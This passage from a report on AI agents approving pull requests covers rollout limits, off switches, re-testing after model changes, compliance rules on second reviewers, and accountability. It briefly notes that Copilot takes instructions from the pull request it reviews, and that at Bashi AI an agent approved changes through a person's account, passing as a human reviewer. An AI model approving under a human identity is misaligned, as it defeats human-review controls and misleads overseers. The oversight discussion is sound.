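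Developers often repair a fault with a new commit instead of undoing the old one. The Claude Code team can also turn off a faulty feature with its flag, which protects users quickly without necessarily involving a revert. An undiscovered security hole leads to no repair. Adams and colleagues add that developers may fix a fault without declaring an incident. They also note that some reverts are only precautionary, so a revert doesn't always mean that the approval was wrong.

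A team's revert rate can seem to fall because recent changes have had less time to be reverted. Suppose a team eventually reverts 2% of each month's changes, half of them within a month of merging and the rest over the next two months. At the end of September, it has reverted 2% of June's changes but at most 1% of September's, so the rate appears to have fallen by at least half even though the code is no better. To avoid this, the team could count only reverts within 30 days of merging and wait until every change is at least that old. News reports that Anthropic's reverts fell by over 40% between June and September don't mention a fixed period, so this delay could account for part of the fall.

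### Limiting the damage from a wrong approval

Tests should run on the code that will enter the main branch. The Claude Code team uses a merge queue, which reruns every check on the latest main code with the new change applied. The queue can catch two changes that pass separately but fail together, but it would not have caught the overload in the insurer example unless one of the checks measured requests per second.

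Gradual release limits how many people a fault can reach. At Anthropic, new behaviour in Claude Code usually goes to employees first, then to customers who get the latest version, and then to those on the stable version. Each stage has to run long enough to reveal a problem. If a fault affects one session in 1,000, a release that covers 500 sessions has a 39% chance of triggering it at least once, and one that covers 5,000 has a chance of over 99%. A person or an automatic alarm also has to notice the error. On the Claude Code team, the change's author and an engineer on weekly on-call duty watch for problems after a release.

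A quick rollback restores the old code but doesn't undo everything the new code did. If the insurer's portal shows one customer's claims to another, or a faulty script deletes records, the harm remains after the rollback. A person should still review and approve changes that could do this kind of damage, even if the agent does well on them in trials.

The team also needs a way to turn the agent off. Help Net Security reports that administrators can disable Claude Approvals. Meta can pause automation for a particular use that has triggered incidents. A team should test its off switch in advance. Pull requests that the agent has already approved may still merge automatically after it is turned off, so someone may have to cancel those approvals. If the branch rules require the agent's approval, turning it off could also stop all merging.

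Limits on volume also help. If an agent approves 200 changes a day and the team discovers a problem after five days, the team has up to 1,000 approvals to recheck. Meta's daily limits on automated sources, described earlier, keep that number down.

### A new trial after a model or policy change

Audits of one version of the agent are weak evidence about the next version. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* advises teams to keep evaluating how much checking they need, because this will change as models improve. It recommends keeping human experts for security-sensitive code, but adds that the work that needs people may change with the next model.

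A model that is better overall can still do worse on one team's code. After changing the model, instructions or policy, the team can run the new version on the planted defects and on a few hundred old pull requests with known outcomes. People then mainly need to read the cases where the verdict changed. If the new version approves something the old one rightly held, the team should return that class of pull request to observe-only mode until it understands why.

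This requires the team to know when the model changes. If the maker updates it without notice, regularly rerunning the tests with planted defects may be the only way to find out.

### Does an agent count as the second person?

Many organisations must follow rules that call for a second person to review code, and most of those rules are older than agent approvals.

SLSA's highest source level, Level 4, requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change on a protected branch. It defines a trusted person as a human authorised by the organisation, so on a plain reading, an agent's approval doesn't count. If a developer submits a change, another person must review it. If an agent submits one under its own account, two people must review it. Reviewers must review the final version, including any edits made during the review.

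SLSA lets an organisation give a "trusted robot" a permanent exception, for example so that it can merge a change that two parties haven't reviewed. Its examples are bots that move code between repositories and Dependabot, which updates dependencies. The exception appears under the heading of robot contributions, which suggests that it covers a robot's own changes rather than its approval of other people's, though a company could argue that its reviewer agent qualifies. SLSA also requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or codebase. A company that uses Copilot would have trouble showing that it meets this condition, because Copilot reads its instructions from the pull request under review. An organisation that lets an agent give the only approval would have a stronger case for claiming Level 3, which requires enforced controls but no second person.

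PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle payment cards, is more open and allows manual reviews, automated reviews or both (version 4.0.1, reproduced in WithPCI's *6.2.3 Bespoke and custom software is reviewed prior to being released*). A further rule, in WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*, applies only to manual reviews. The reviewer must be someone other than the author, and management must approve the change before release. The person who approves it for management can't be the author or the reviewer, so a manual review involves at least three people.

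On the permissive reading, an agent's review counts as automated, so the rule about people doesn't apply. The standard would then require more people for a manual review than for an automated one. Semgrep's *From Gatekeepers to Guardrails* goes further and argues that an automated control can replace manual review if a company shows that it is at least as secure. Semgrep sells such controls. On the stricter reading, "automated" refers to tools such as code scanners, and the standard's explanatory notes, which are not part of the requirement, still describe a formal review and sign-off by management.

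It is unclear from the standard's text whether automated review was meant to include a language model's judgement. The standard's governing body took comments on this version between December 2023 and January 2024, according to PCI SSC's *Just published PCI DSS v4.0.1*, well before Copilot could approve a pull request. A company should agree with its assessor on an interpretation before it removes human reviewers from code that handles card data. Under either interpretation, it must show that the reviews look for security vulnerabilities and that developers fix them before release.

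Scorecard, a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation that rates the security practices of software projects, is the clearest of the three. According to its documentation, reviews by bots, including AI, don't count as code review because they give no confidence that a second person understands the change. Bot analysis may count towards a separate code-scanning criterion. A project loses seven of the ten points for code review if one change by a person goes unreviewed, and all ten if several do.

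Scorecard measures compliance with this rule only roughly. It checks whether about the last 30 commits were approved, or were merged by someone other than their author. An agent that approves changes through a person's account, as happened at Bashi AI, would probably pass as a human reviewer.

### Who answers for a merged fault?

GitHub advises developers that they are responsible for the code they commit, even if an AI wrote it. Spargo reports that a person remains accountable for every change the Claude Code team releases. Smith points out that an agent can't be fired and doesn't attend the meeting where a team discusses what went wrong, so it can't take over a human reviewer's share of the responsibility.

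These working rules don't settle legal liability, which depends on contracts and local law. They are also harder to apply when an agent opens the pull request. In the documentation fix described in the first section, a product manager only asked whether a correction was under way, and an agent wrote and submitted it. If that change had contained a serious error, the product manager, the documentation reviewer and whoever wrote the approval policy could each have had reason to think someone else was responsible.

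A team can avoid this by naming the responsible people in advance. The person who requests a change could answer for what it is meant to do, and the owner of the approval policy could answer for letting the agent approve that class of change. The engineer on call would handle the immediate repair. For the insurer's leap-year error, the engineer would roll back the release and the developer would correct the calculation. The policy's owner would then decide whether the agent should keep approving changes to payment dates.
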